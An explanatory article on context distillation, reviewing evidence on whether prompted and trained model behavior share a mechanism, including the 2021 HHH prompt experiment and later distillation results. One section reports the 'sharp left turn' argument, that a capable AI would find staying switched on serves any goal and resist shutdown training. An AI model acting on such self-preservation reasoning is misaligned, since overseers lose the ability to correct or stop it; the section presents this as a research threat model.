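# Context distillation and whether prompted and trained behavior share a mechanism

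## Prompts, weights and the question of a shared mechanism

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a prompt as it does with that prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described it as a way to build the effect of a long prompt into the model itself. Developers have since used it for safety rules, personality, task instructions and facts. It often works well, which raises the question of whether a model that follows an instruction in its prompt runs the same computation as a model that has learned the instruction through training.

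### Two ways to change what a model writes

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given everything so far, it gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so that an answer grows token by token. In mathematical terms the model is a conditional distribution. If x is a user's request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

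p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its output, which can include much more than the request. Companies that deploy a model usually start the context with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. With such added text c, the distribution becomes p_θ(y | x, c). Changing either c or θ can therefore change the model's answers.

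A developer who wants a model to refuse requests for help with building a weapon can say so in the system prompt or fine-tune the model. The prompt is easier. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Here, the developer pairs dangerous requests with refusals and adjusts the weights until the model is likely to refuse with no instruction in the context. Meta combined the two methods for its chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's engineers put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of requests, collected the safer answers that resulted, and then fine-tuned the model on those answers without the line. Llama 2-Chat also came with a default safety prompt. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that Meta removed this prompt from the official code after launch, giving up some safety for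 helpfulness.

A prompt takes minutes to write and stops working when someone deletes it, and the model has to process it again for every query. Training the behavior into the weights removes this repeated processing, but *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that each new context then needs its own optimization run, which is too slow for interactive use.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior that comes from instructions or examples in its context, with the weights unchanged. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, whether various statements were things it would say. Before each question, they put up to 128 sample exchanges answered as a psychopath would answer them. A few samples made little difference, but over a short range of further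 samples the model's answers shifted to match the persona, then levelled off. When the behavior is acting on stated values, in-context learning is usually called in-context alignment.

A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged and influences the answer only through the activations, the intermediate values a network computes afresh for each input. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations that any later input produces. The hypothesis of a shared mechanism is that the fine-tuned model, given the request without the prompt, carries out the same computation that the prompt would have caused. The alternative is that it produces similar words through a different computation.

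Developers can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by training a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of added weights. For a weight matrix W, the adapter supplies two thin matrices B and A whose product has the same shape as W, and the network uses W + αBA, where α is a scaling factor. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, but an adapter of rank 8 (eight columns in B, eight rows in A) describes its change to that matrix with about 66,000 numbers. Adapters are convenient for research on mechanism because the whole effect of training is contained in a separate object that researchers can remove, inspect or compare with the effect of a prompt.

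The word "distillation" comes from an older technique in which a small model, the student, learns to imitate a large one, the teacher, so that it can come close to its skill while using less compute. In context distillation, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) defines it, the teacher and the student are the same language model, and only the teacher has access to the context. The student therefore has to learn the context's effect.

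Training of this kind usually uses KL divergence to measure how far the student's probability distribution is from the teacher's. The divergence is zero only when the two are equal. At each position in an answer, one divides the teacher's probability for each possible next token by the student's, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighting them by the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that after a dangerous request, a teacher with a safety prompt gives 90 percent to "Sorry" and 10 percent to "Sure", and the student gives the reverse. The divergence is then about 1.76 (with natural logarithms). Once training has brought the student to 80 percent for "Sorry" and 20 percent for "Sure", it is about 0.04.

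Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a symmetric version of this gap for real refusals in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They compared a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, with and without a safety prompt on 500 harmful requests. The gap peaked within the first ten tokens of the answer and shrank after the thirtieth, and it was especially large on openers such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". So the prompt had most of its effect where an answer turns into compliance or refusal. They then trained the model without the prompt to match the model with it.

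### What "interchangeable" can mean

People who call prompting and training interchangeable may be making different claims, and evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support another.

The most modest claim is that outputs match on ordinary inputs. The prompted model (original weights, context present) and the distilled model (trained weights, context absent) answer alike when given the sort of request used in training. Benchmark scores and KL divergence are direct evidence for or against this claim, but the choice of measure matters. Fu and colleagues also examined a student trained by plain fine-tuning on refusals the model itself had written. That student became less likely to begin with several of the compliant openers, but it remained a substantial distance from its safety-prompted teacher, partly because of formatting tokens such as "Title". A simple count of refusals could easily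 miss this difference.

The claim that the prompted and trained models also behave alike on unusual inputs and under pressure is a bigger one. It can be tested with jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model break its rules), very long conversations, instructions that contradict the original ones, tasks far from the training data, and further fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues ran their trained models against jailbreaks that adapt to the target, to check that the models had not merely learned to pass standard refusal tests. Showing whether the prompted and trained models are interchangeable requires running the same attacks on both, since either may resist an attack that works on the other.

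There are some reasons to expect prompting and training to work differently. Askell and colleagues suggested that when data are very scarce, a prompt may be "qualitatively different" from fine-tuning, because the prompt imposes a prior (a starting assumption about what kind of text this is), while fine-tuning changes the model's expectations about the underlying data. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) lists known weaknesses of fine-tuning on a single new piece of knowledge: models generalize it poorly, often fail to give up an ingrained contrary belief, and miss much of what it implies. The effects of training can also weaken on inputs less like the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment in which a model was trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before the final fine-tuning. The choice of documents affected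 alignment scores on questions close to the documents but hardly changed them on more realistic chat and agent tests.

The strongest claim is that prompted and trained behavior come from the same internal computation. Matching text alone cannot establish this, however much of it there is. Two sorting programs can return identical lists by different steps, and the difference may show only when a list is too long for one of them. The evidence has to come from inside the network. Researchers can test whether a prompt and training push activations in the same direction, or whether disabling one component removes both effects.

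How much has to match before two computations count as one is partly a matter of choice. Bigelow and colleagues compared in-context examples with activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed direction to a model's activations. They treat the model as having a degree of belief in a persona, and write the log odds of that belief as a sum:

log odds after the examples = log odds before them + weight of evidence in the examples

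In this account, steering shifts the starting odds and examples add evidence. When fitted to the model's answers, the account predicted the model's behavior at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. Two interventions may therefore change the same internal quantity by different routes. This evidence concerns steering rather than fine-tuning, and a formula can fit the answers even if the network doesn't compute its terms. Still, anyone who claims a shared mechanism needs to specify whether the interventions share only the quantity they change or also the route by which they change it.

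### An argument from easy transfer

A shared mechanism matters for more than curiosity, because an optimistic argument about alignment (getting AI systems to act on the values their developers intend) depends on it. The argument is a reconstruction from claims that different authors have made separately:

1. Values stated in text work through in-context learning.
2. Training can move those values from the context into the weights with little loss.
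3. One mechanism handles whatever moves that easily between context and weights.
4. Therefore alignment should improve along with the ability to learn from context.

Askell and colleagues' findings support premise 1. A prompt made of sample conversations was enough to make a model act like a helpful assistant, and the benefits grew with model size. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) gives a reason this should work. A model that has only had its initial training on large amounts of text can simulate many characters. Such a prompt conditions the model, in the probabilistic sense, so that the most likely continuation is what a helpful character would write.

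The source for premise 2 is again the 2021 paper, which reports that prompts "can be 'context distilled' back into the original model". Charakorn and colleagues describe safety and alignment prompts as "prime candidates" for context distillation, since these prompts otherwise have to stay in the context for as long as the model is in service.

Premise 3 is harder to attribute to anyone. The closest published statement is in *The persona selection model*, which cites work on directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. It says that the same representations mediate the shifts in character caused by prompts and by training, and it suggests regarding training as a kind of conditioning too. That claim is based on measurements inside networks. The reconstruction adds the inference from ease of transfer to a single mechanism.

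An early version of the conclusion appeared in a linkpost on the forum LessWrong for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The post's author took the finding that "alignability scales with model size" as evidence that stronger AIs have better internal models of human values, and that a few well-chosen weight updates can connect those internal models to the AI's output. One reader called the takeaway unjustified, arguing that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects alignment to be very hard, would have predicted the same results, so they were hardly evidence against his view.

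### The worry that capabilities generalize further

Yudkowsky's view belongs to a line of thought that directly contradicts the conclusion. Its best-known statement is Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects that some AI system will at some point begin to generalize far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment will not generalize with it. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

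The argument is that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately, and those lessons have a simple logical structure, so good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". The system's goals can still vary freely, and no comparable force pulls them toward the ones its developers prefer. Yudkowsky argues that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief, through failed predictions, but not at a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. Soares adds that capability can erode alignment, since a system that reasons well about means will find that staying switched on serves almost any goal, including goals that conflict with its training to accept shutdown. The main analogy is with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced a species that invented condoms.

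Soares also says in advance that no one should be reassured if language models do as well on moral dilemmas as on other questions, because a system can know what people value without having that as its aim. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a similar argument. Neural network training favors simple solutions, and the essay argues that this bias helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps acting on human values. It does not attribute the poor generalization of alignment mainly to AIs misunderstanding what their supervisors want.

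In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues against the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models, the networks that score a system's outputs during training, are often small additions to a large model and work anyway. A system unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad and will generally do fine, but there is no such simple rule for acting competently under uncertainty. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Human writing also discusses values so often that a model learns them with almost no extra training. Millidge does not consider alignment solved, and admits to not fully understanding how training instills values in the part of a system that acts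 without explicit planning. A strong optimizer might also find and exploit flaws in a weaker reward model.

Steven Byrnes (2025) writes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about how robust an AI's motivation is. An AI that is robustly motivated to be helpful can apply that motivation in situations nobody foresaw, including ones beyond its present skill. Pessimists doubt that the motivation is robust in a system that keeps learning on its own, because each discovery gives it new options and new concepts for understanding its old aims. Optimists often picture people checking the system's work at nearly every step, which is how people mostly used language models when Byrnes wrote. Byrnes doubts that this will last and is mostly pessimistic.

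## The 2021 experiment with a helpful, honest and harmless prompt

In an experiment published in December 2021, Askell and colleagues wanted a general assistant that would be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). They began with the simplest intervention they could think of, a prompt, and used context distillation to avoid processing that prompt with every query. Context distillation takes up a small part of a long paper, most of which is about training models to rank answers by quality. But the details of these few tests matter because the claim that a prompt can be moved into a model's weights with little loss goes back to them.

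### The prompt and the models

The prompt consists of 14 invented conversations between people and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words long. Two of the researchers, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, wrote it ad hoc, before the team had any evaluations to tune it against. The full text is in jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models* on GitHub. A short opening paragraph introduces an assistant that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". In the conversations, the assistant explains why people salt pasta water, flattens a nested Python dictionary, and helps a person with a tingling hand decide between urgent care and the emergency room. When someone asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, the assistant first suggests Google or Wikipedia. The person has no internet access, so the assistant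 says what it remembers, with caveats, and asks them to double-check it.

The assistant in the prompt never refuses a dangerous request. It comes closest when a person demands to know whether women should stay home as housewives. The assistant won't give a verdict on a contested moral question, and reports the United Nations' position on women's rights instead. Because the prompt has no example of refusing a dangerous request, any improvement in how models handle harmful requests had to come from something more general than copying an example.

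The researchers tried the prompt on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Each had trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly web pages and books, with about a tenth Python code. None could read more than 8,192 tokens at once, and the prompt filled most of that space.

### Conditioning on a text and training on it

The obvious way to do without a prompt is to fine-tune the model on the prompt's own text. Askell and colleagues use probabilities to describe how this differs from prompting. If C is the prompt and X is any other text, the model starts with a distribution P(X) over text in general. Fine-tuning on C moves P(X) toward P(C), the distribution of texts like the prompt, so the model assigns such texts higher probability. Putting C in the context leaves P(X) unchanged, and the model instead computes P(X|C), the probability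 of X given that C comes just before it.

The researchers used counting to illustrate the difference between prompting and fine-tuning. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number, then 65, and so on. A model fine-tuned on the same list learns that texts tend to count upward from 1. With an empty context, it doesn't expect 64, because no text in its training began there, although it quickly picks up the pattern once a count has started. In a small experiment, the models became very confident about counting with enough fine-tuning, but they never learned to start at 64.

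The researchers also plotted the models' errors in counting against Laplace's rule of thumb that if the sun has risen n times in a row, the chance that it fails to rise tomorrow is about 1 in n. After 63 unbroken steps, the chance that the next number breaks the pattern would be about 1.6 percent. By this rule, a model that sees the count only in its context should grow more confident with each number it reads.

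The same difference applies to the HHH prompt. Fine-tuning a model on the 14 conversations trains it to predict conversations like those, but the developers wanted a model that would behave as if the conversations were in its prompt. The dataset was also tiny, at 4,600 words, and training heavily on so little text can damage a model's other abilities.

Context distillation gets around both difficulties by training on the prompted model's predictions. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

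L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, which is given the prompt C followed by the text X, and p_θ is the model in training, which is given only X. C is fixed, while X is drawn from a large body of ordinary text. In the counting example, this loss would train p_θ to predict 64 first when X is empty, as the prompted model does and the fine-tuned model never learned to do.

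The researchers placed the prompt, followed by a label opening a new user's turn, in front of many text samples. Half of the samples were generic training text, and half were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, with the answers labelled as the assistant's. Each sequence had room for about 1,500 tokens after the prompt. The researchers ran the 52-billion-parameter model over each sequence once and stored the probabilities of the 50 likeliest next tokens at each position, along with the total probability of all other tokens in its vocabulary of about 65,000. Then they trained students to reproduce those 51 numbers without the prompt. Neither teacher nor student generated any text, whereas many later methods train on text generated by one of them.

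The results for smaller models are harder to interpret because the prompted 52-billion-parameter model was the teacher for students of every size. Only the largest student learned from a prompted copy of itself. The others were also learning from a bigger model, as in ordinary distillation, which might have helped them or given them a target they couldn't reach.

### How closely the outputs matched

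The researchers wrote about 200 test questions, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a category called "other". Each question came with a better and a worse answer, and a model scored a point if it favored the better one. Long answers have lower probabilities than short ones simply because they contain more tokens, so the main results used a score that corrects for this:

I(a, q) = log [ P(a | q) / P(a) ]

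The score measures how much the question q raises the probability of the answer a. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. The prompt raised the scores and made them improve faster with model size. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. Scores rose on harmlessness too, although the prompt contains no refusals of harmful requests. All the models did best on honesty, which the researchers found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up in conversation.

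In one of the honesty questions, which appears in Bai, Jones and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a person asks how US presidential elections work. The better answer admits ignorance and suggests Google, while the worse one is a long, fluent explanation with mistakes in it. The assistant in the HHH prompt responds the same way as the better answer when asked about Bangladesh, and Olsson and Kaplan, who wrote the prompt, also helped write the test. So some of the improvement may reflect a shared idea of what a good answer looks like. People also don't always agree on the answers, and Bai and colleagues cite a mean human score of 75 percent. Since a model only has to choose between two finished answers, a prompted and a distilled model could tie on the test and still write quite different answers.

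To measure toxicity, Askell and colleagues had each model complete 1,000 sentence openings, half of them labelled toxic, 25 times each. An automated classifier scored the completions from 0 to 1. Without the prompt or distillation, larger models wrote more toxic text. After non-toxic openings, both methods reduced toxicity significantly and by similar amounts. After toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size, and distillation performed much like prompting in models with around 12 billion parameters or more.

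The size of that reduction is hard to interpret because, for the prompted and distilled models, the researchers wrapped each opening in a request from a user who wanted help completing the sentence with "something non-toxic". Some of the improvement could therefore come from following this request rather than from the character in the prompt. The comparison between prompting and distillation is more reliable, because both kinds of model received the request. Unless stopped, the models also went on to write the user's reply, typically a cheerful thank-you. These replies lowered the toxicity score by more than the interventions did, so the researchers blocked the models from writing them.

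Distillation slightly improved the largest models' performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models would do worse. This result comes from the corrected version of the paper; an earlier version scored the task in a non-standard way. The result compares distilled models with plain ones, so it shows that distillation had an effect but not how close that effect was to the prompt's. The researchers also found that using some TruthfulQA questions as a prompt helped much more than the HHH prompt, and concluded that the benchmark was not a difficult alignment challenge on its own.

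The team tested whether improving the model's behavior reduced its performance on Lambada, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The prompt and distillation each lowered accuracy slightly, and the drop depended little on model size. Changing the format of the passages affected accuracy much more than either.

The researchers also tested the prompt on two sets of short Python problems, using versions of the models with extra training on code. The prompt made smaller models worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better. The researchers reported no coding results for distilled models, so the improvement is not evidence about distillation.

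### Human comparisons

In the most direct comparison, contractors chatted with two models at once, saw one reply from each at every turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. The team collected about 6,000 of these choices. According to the instructions that jareddk posted with the prompt, contractors could bring any text-based task, such as a recipe for a cherry tart or a bug in some JavaScript. Most of the comparisons were between fully prompted models of different sizes, but the researchers also compared the two largest with their distilled versions and with versions prompted with a single sample conversation.

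| Model | Opponent | Share of choices won |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, distilled | 13B, full prompt | 46% |
| 52B, distilled | 52B, full prompt | 46% |
| 13B, one-conversation prompt | 13B, full prompt | 44% |
| 52B, one-conversation prompt | 52B, full prompt | 47% |
| 13B, full prompt | 52B, full prompt | 45% |
| 3B, full prompt | 13B, full prompt | 34% |

(B stands for billion parameters.)

Across the first two rows, contractors preferred the prompted model about 53 percent of the time, which Askell and colleagues called weak evidence that distillation had degraded performance somewhat. The other rows make this small loss harder to interpret. Contractors barely distinguished the 13-billion-parameter model from one four times its size, though the researchers didn't believe the two were equally capable. They attributed the result to the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish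 quickly. If contractors could miss that difference, they could also miss a real difference between a prompted model and its distilled copy.

The results with one sample conversation also complicate the case for distillation. At 52 billion parameters, a model with one conversation in its context did about as well against the fully prompted model as the model distilled from all 14 did. This doesn't show that distillation failed, because contractors may have mostly noticed whether the model behaved like an assistant at all, and one conversation is enough to produce that behavior. The test included no model that had neither a prompt nor distillation, since such a model would probably not have kept to the dialogue format.

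### A control that weakens the case

Another experiment, in the appendix, compared distillation with simply fine-tuning on the prompt's text. Distillation helped more on the 200 or so HHH questions. But when the researchers put two human-assistant conversations before each question, the fine-tuned model improved, and distillation's advantage became much less significant.

The counting example suggests why. A model fine-tuned on 1 to 63 can count but has no sign that a count is already under way until it is given a few numbers. Similarly, the model fine-tuned on the 14 conversations may have learned how the assistant behaves and lacked only a sign that such a conversation was under way. If so, much of what distillation added on this test was a tendency to take the assistant's role without a cue. A developer who wants to remove the prompt entirely needs that tendency, but the result is then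 weaker evidence that distillation captures a prompt's content in a way that ordinary fine-tuning can't. The control covered only the HHH questions, not toxicity or evaluations by human judges.

### Limits of the prompt and of the tests

Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to produce a fully aligned model. They worried that a prompted model might only imitate a blend of its training data, and so never do better than that data. Honesty was their main example. An honest assistant should be accurate about its own abilities, but a model imitating honest-sounding people may imply that it can book a flight when it cannot. They also pointed out that future models would go through several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and training strengthens behavior that earns a high score. Methods that work on a pure text predictor might not work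 on those models.

They were more hopeful about distillation as a tool, and thought it might allow prompts too long for the context window. Repeated distillation might even give a model something like "a long-term memory or pseudo-identity". Anthropic's first use of it was more modest. Bai and colleagues used the distilled 52-billion-parameter model when they began collecting human feedback for reinforcement learning, and reported that it performed similarly to the prompted one. The company had dropped this step by the end of 2022 because, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022), distillation brought little benefit compared with the much larger gains from reinforcement learning.

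None of the 2021 tests had people try to break the models. Anthropic did this the following year. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that the 14-conversation prompt protected the models no discernibly better than a prompt with one ordinary conversation. They noted that this was inconsistent with the 2021 results and suggested that the fixed toxicity prompts used in 2021 were less adversarial than a determined person. They did not report separate results for prompted and distilled models, so their experiment can't show whether the two would have failed under the same attacks.

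The 2021 researchers did not compare the models' internal computations either. The training loss depends only on next-token probabilities, so a student could match its teacher's outputs while computing them differently. The 13-billion-parameter student, for example, has 40 layers but was trained on targets from a 64-layer network. Contractors found its replies nearly as good as those of the prompted model of the same size, which had no part in its training.

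## How a prompt is distilled and how much of its effect survives

Most methods since 2021 train on text that the teacher or the student generates, so a developer can distill a prompt for almost any task without first collecting good answers. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) described the general procedure.

### The procedure

The developer supplies four components:

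1. An input distribution, which is a source of raw inputs for the task, such as movie reviews if the task is to judge their tone. The inputs need no labels, and the model can write them itself after seeing a few samples.
2. A teacher template, which wraps each input in the full prompt, with its instructions, examples and explanations.
3. A student template, which wraps the same input in a much shorter prompt, or in nothing at all.
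4. An answer extractor, which keeps the part of the teacher's output that the student should learn to produce.

Each round of training starts with a raw input x. The teacher reads x inside its template T and writes an output y, and the extractor f trims y to f(y). Training then adjusts the student's weights so that f(y) becomes more likely when the student reads x inside its own template S. The teacher's weights stay fixed. In symbols, with p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the student, training maximizes the average of

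log p_θ( f(y) | S(x) ), with y sampled from p₀( · | T(x) )

A single sampled answer carries little information about how likely the alternatives were, so Snell and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities at each token, using the KL divergence. To save memory, they estimated the teacher's probabilities from 100 random draws per token.

Distillation trains the student's weights to reproduce only the effect of what differs between the teacher's template and the student's. If both contain the task description but only the teacher's contains explanations, the student learns the effect of the explanations. In the 2021 experiment, the student's template added nothing to the input, and the extractor kept the teacher's entire output.

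The extractor matters when the teacher writes out its reasoning. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher, T5-small, on 500 worked sums until it could add 8-digit numbers with 93 percent accuracy by writing intermediate steps on a scratchpad. The extractor discarded the steps and kept the final sum. A student trained on those sums went from 0 to 95 percent accuracy without writing any steps, while two other training schemes with the same amount of data reached 72 and 61 percent. The student and teacher give nearly all the same answers, but their computations differ in at least one respect, because the teacher reads back the steps it has written and the student writes none.

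### What the two objectives penalize

Off-policy distillation trains on text that the teacher wrote. For a context c, an input x and an answer y, its usual loss is the average over inputs and answers of

L_off = (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( p₀( · | x, c, y_<t) ‖ p_θ( · | x, y_<t) ), with y sampled from p₀( · | x, c)

The sum runs over the |y| positions in the answer, and y_<t is the part of the answer before position t. This is the forward KL divergence because the teacher's distribution comes first. It is large when the student assigns low probability to a token that the teacher assigns high probability.

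On-policy distillation lets the student write the answer, without the context, and has the teacher score it with the context. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, used the loss

L_on = (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( p_θ( · | x, y_<t) ‖ p₀( · | x, c, y_<t) ), with y sampled from p_θ( · | x)

This is the reverse divergence. It is large when the student often does something the teacher would rarely do.

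Suppose a model refuses a certain dangerous request with probability 0.2 without its safety prompt and 0.9 with it, and that it can only refuse or comply. The two divergences, in nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), are

forward: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

reverse: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36

The large term in the forward divergence comes from refusals the student fails to make, and in the reverse divergence from the student complying where the teacher seldom would. Minimizing either divergence makes the student refuse more often, and both reach zero only when its refusal probability is 0.9, the teacher's rate. If training overshot to 0.95, minimizing either one would lower it again.

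The forward and reverse divergences can push the student with very different strength, though. Let q be the student's probability of refusing and z = ln(q/(1 − q)) its log odds. As z rises, the forward divergence changes at the rate q − 0.9 and the reverse at the rate q(1 − q)(z − 2.20), where 0.9 is the teacher's probability of refusing and 2.20 its log odds. At q = 0.2 the rates are similar, −0.70 and −0.57. For a student that refuses one time in a thousand, they are −0.90 and −0.009, so the reverse divergence barely moves this student, although it is further from the teacher than the student at q = 0.2.

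The forward and reverse divergences also differ when there are several good answers. Suppose the teacher opens with "Sorry" 45 percent of the time, "I can't" 45 percent and "Sure" 10 percent, while the student uses these openings 89, 1 and 10 percent of the time. The forward divergence is 1.41 because the student has nearly lost one of the teacher's usual openings. The reverse divergence is only 0.57 because the student rarely writes anything the teacher would avoid. For this reason, researchers call the forward divergence mode-covering and the reverse mode-seeking.

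Whether the teacher or the student writes the training text matters separately from the direction of the divergence. A teacher with a safety prompt will nearly always begin its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal, so a student trained on the teacher's text is rarely trained to continue an answer that begins with "Sure". In use, however, the student continues from its own words. Ye and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias, and on-policy training removes it by having the teacher score the student's own openings.

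### How much of the effect transfers

Snell and colleagues tested instruction distillation on ten language tasks with TK-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model they had trained to follow written task descriptions. The teacher received a description and four examples, two of which showed wrong answers, and scored 43.4 on Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. The student received only the raw input. It scored 9.0 before distillation, since it had no indication of which task to do, and 34.7 afterwards, while processing about one-eleventh as many tokens as the teacher. Some of that gain must come from learning which task goes with which kind of input.

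They then distilled examples that show how to turn an English question into SQL, a language for querying databases. A code model with four such examples in its context got 27.7 percent of new questions right, and its distilled copy got 22.1 percent. With eight examples, the two nearly tied at 28.2 and 27.9 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached 13.4 percent with four and 18.9 percent with eight. This comparison with fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss, because the distilled copy was also trained on new questions that the model had generated and then answered with the examples in its context.

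Distilling facts is a different kind of test, since a model can't infer an unseen document's contents from a question. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) distilled about 200 documents at a time from each of four sources, which were New York Times articles, Wikipedia, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The model wrote 30 training questions for every test question, without seeing the test questions, and answered them with the relevant document in its context. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter to reproduce the probabilities of those answers without the document. This raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on questions about the newspaper articles from 38.2 to 93.6 percent.

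That is close to the 96.3 percent the original model reached when a search system fetched documents for it. But the search system sometimes fetched the wrong documents. The model scored 98.1 percent when the right document was always in the context, which is the better measure of what a prompt can do. By this measure, distillation kept between 88 and 92 percent of the documents' benefit across the four sources.

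Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts that earlier researchers had optimized, one for answering medical exam questions and one for recognizing hateful or offensive text. The second is a "safety" prompt in the sense of content moderation, so its test does not measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The students trained for only 50 steps of 128 answers each.

*Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski et al., 2024) trained LoRA adapters off-policy for a wide range of prompts, often in about five minutes. It distilled two news items about the arrest of Telegram's founder, one after the other, and tested the model on 20 handwritten questions.

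| What the researchers distilled | No context | Distilled | With context | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (Snell and colleagues) | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 | 75% |
| Four SQL examples (Snell and colleagues) | 0.3 | 22.1 | 27.7 | 80% |
| Eight SQL examples (Snell and colleagues) | 0.3 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 99% |
| Newspaper articles (Kujanpää and colleagues) | 38.2 | 93.6 | 98.1 | 92% |
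| Two news items (Bhargava and colleagues) | 5 | 77.5 | 80 | 97% |
| Medical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B (Ye and colleagues) | 68.4 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 218% |
| Moderation prompt, Llama-3.2-3B (Ye and colleagues) | 30.7 | 83.1 | 69.5 | 135% |

(The first row gives Rouge-L scores and the others percentages correct. The last column divides the student's improvement by the improvement from the context.)

A share above 100 percent means that the student behaves differently from its teacher, since an exact match would earn the teacher's score. Ye and colleagues suggest that their students benefited from practice problems that the prompted model never saw. Their way of choosing results also favors the trained models. They saved a copy of the student every two steps and, for the system prompts, averaged the three copies with the best test accuracy, while the prompted model had no such selection. That could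 account for a few points on a 500-question test, but hardly for the 13.6 points in the last row. In that row, the unprompted model scored well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions, so it probably often failed to answer in the required format. Training may have taught it the format more reliably than the prompt did.

A small gap between the distilled and prompted models can overstate how much of a prompt's effect survives. Bhargava and colleagues also distilled sets of worked examples for six benchmarks in math, coding, science and common sense, and came within 1.4 percentage points of the prompted model on all of them. On one, ASDiv, the examples had raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, so coming within 1.4 points there is no evidence of transfer. On instructions about how to respond, their distilled models came within 8 percent of the prompted ones.

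### Which inputs the training covers

A student can learn the right behavior but attach it to the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues trained a student to do four classification tasks, each identified by a number. The teacher read a task's instructions, while the student saw only a label such as "[0]" and the text to classify. They then shuffled the numbers, trained the student again and tested it on the new assignment. When the training inputs for each number came only from the matching task, the student got 68 percent right under the correct number and 61 percent under a wrong one, so it was mostly ignoring the number and going by the type of text.

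When the training mixed all four kinds of text under every number, the student got 70 percent right under the correct number and only 16 percent under a wrong one. The other student scored 68 percent under the correct number, so the difference between them showed up only under wrong numbers. Even the student trained on the mixed text scored 44 percent under the wrong number on one task, which involved titles for short stories.

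How many facts the student learns depends largely on how many questions it trains on. In Kujanpää and colleagues' experiments, a student trained on five questions per test question answered 83.0 percent of the questions about the newspaper articles correctly. With 30 it got 93.7 percent, and with 200 it got 96.8 percent, close to the 98.1 percent of a model given the right document in its prompt. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities. Fine-tuning on the teacher's sampled answers alone needed roughly ten times as many questions to match what distillation achieved with 20.

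Distillation also depends on how many of the teacher's token probabilities the student sees. When Bhargava and colleagues trained a student on a prompt about reversing its input, it failed to generalize if it saw fewer than a certain number of the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. They suspect that a larger training set would lower this threshold.

The student models trained by Kujanpää and colleagues did less well on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different documents. Each of their training questions had drawn on a single paragraph. Distillation raised Llama-3-8B's score from 53.0 to 73.7 percent, short of the 79.5 percent it reached with a search system's help. The model could therefore use the facts in some reasoning that its training had not covered, but less well than when it could read them.

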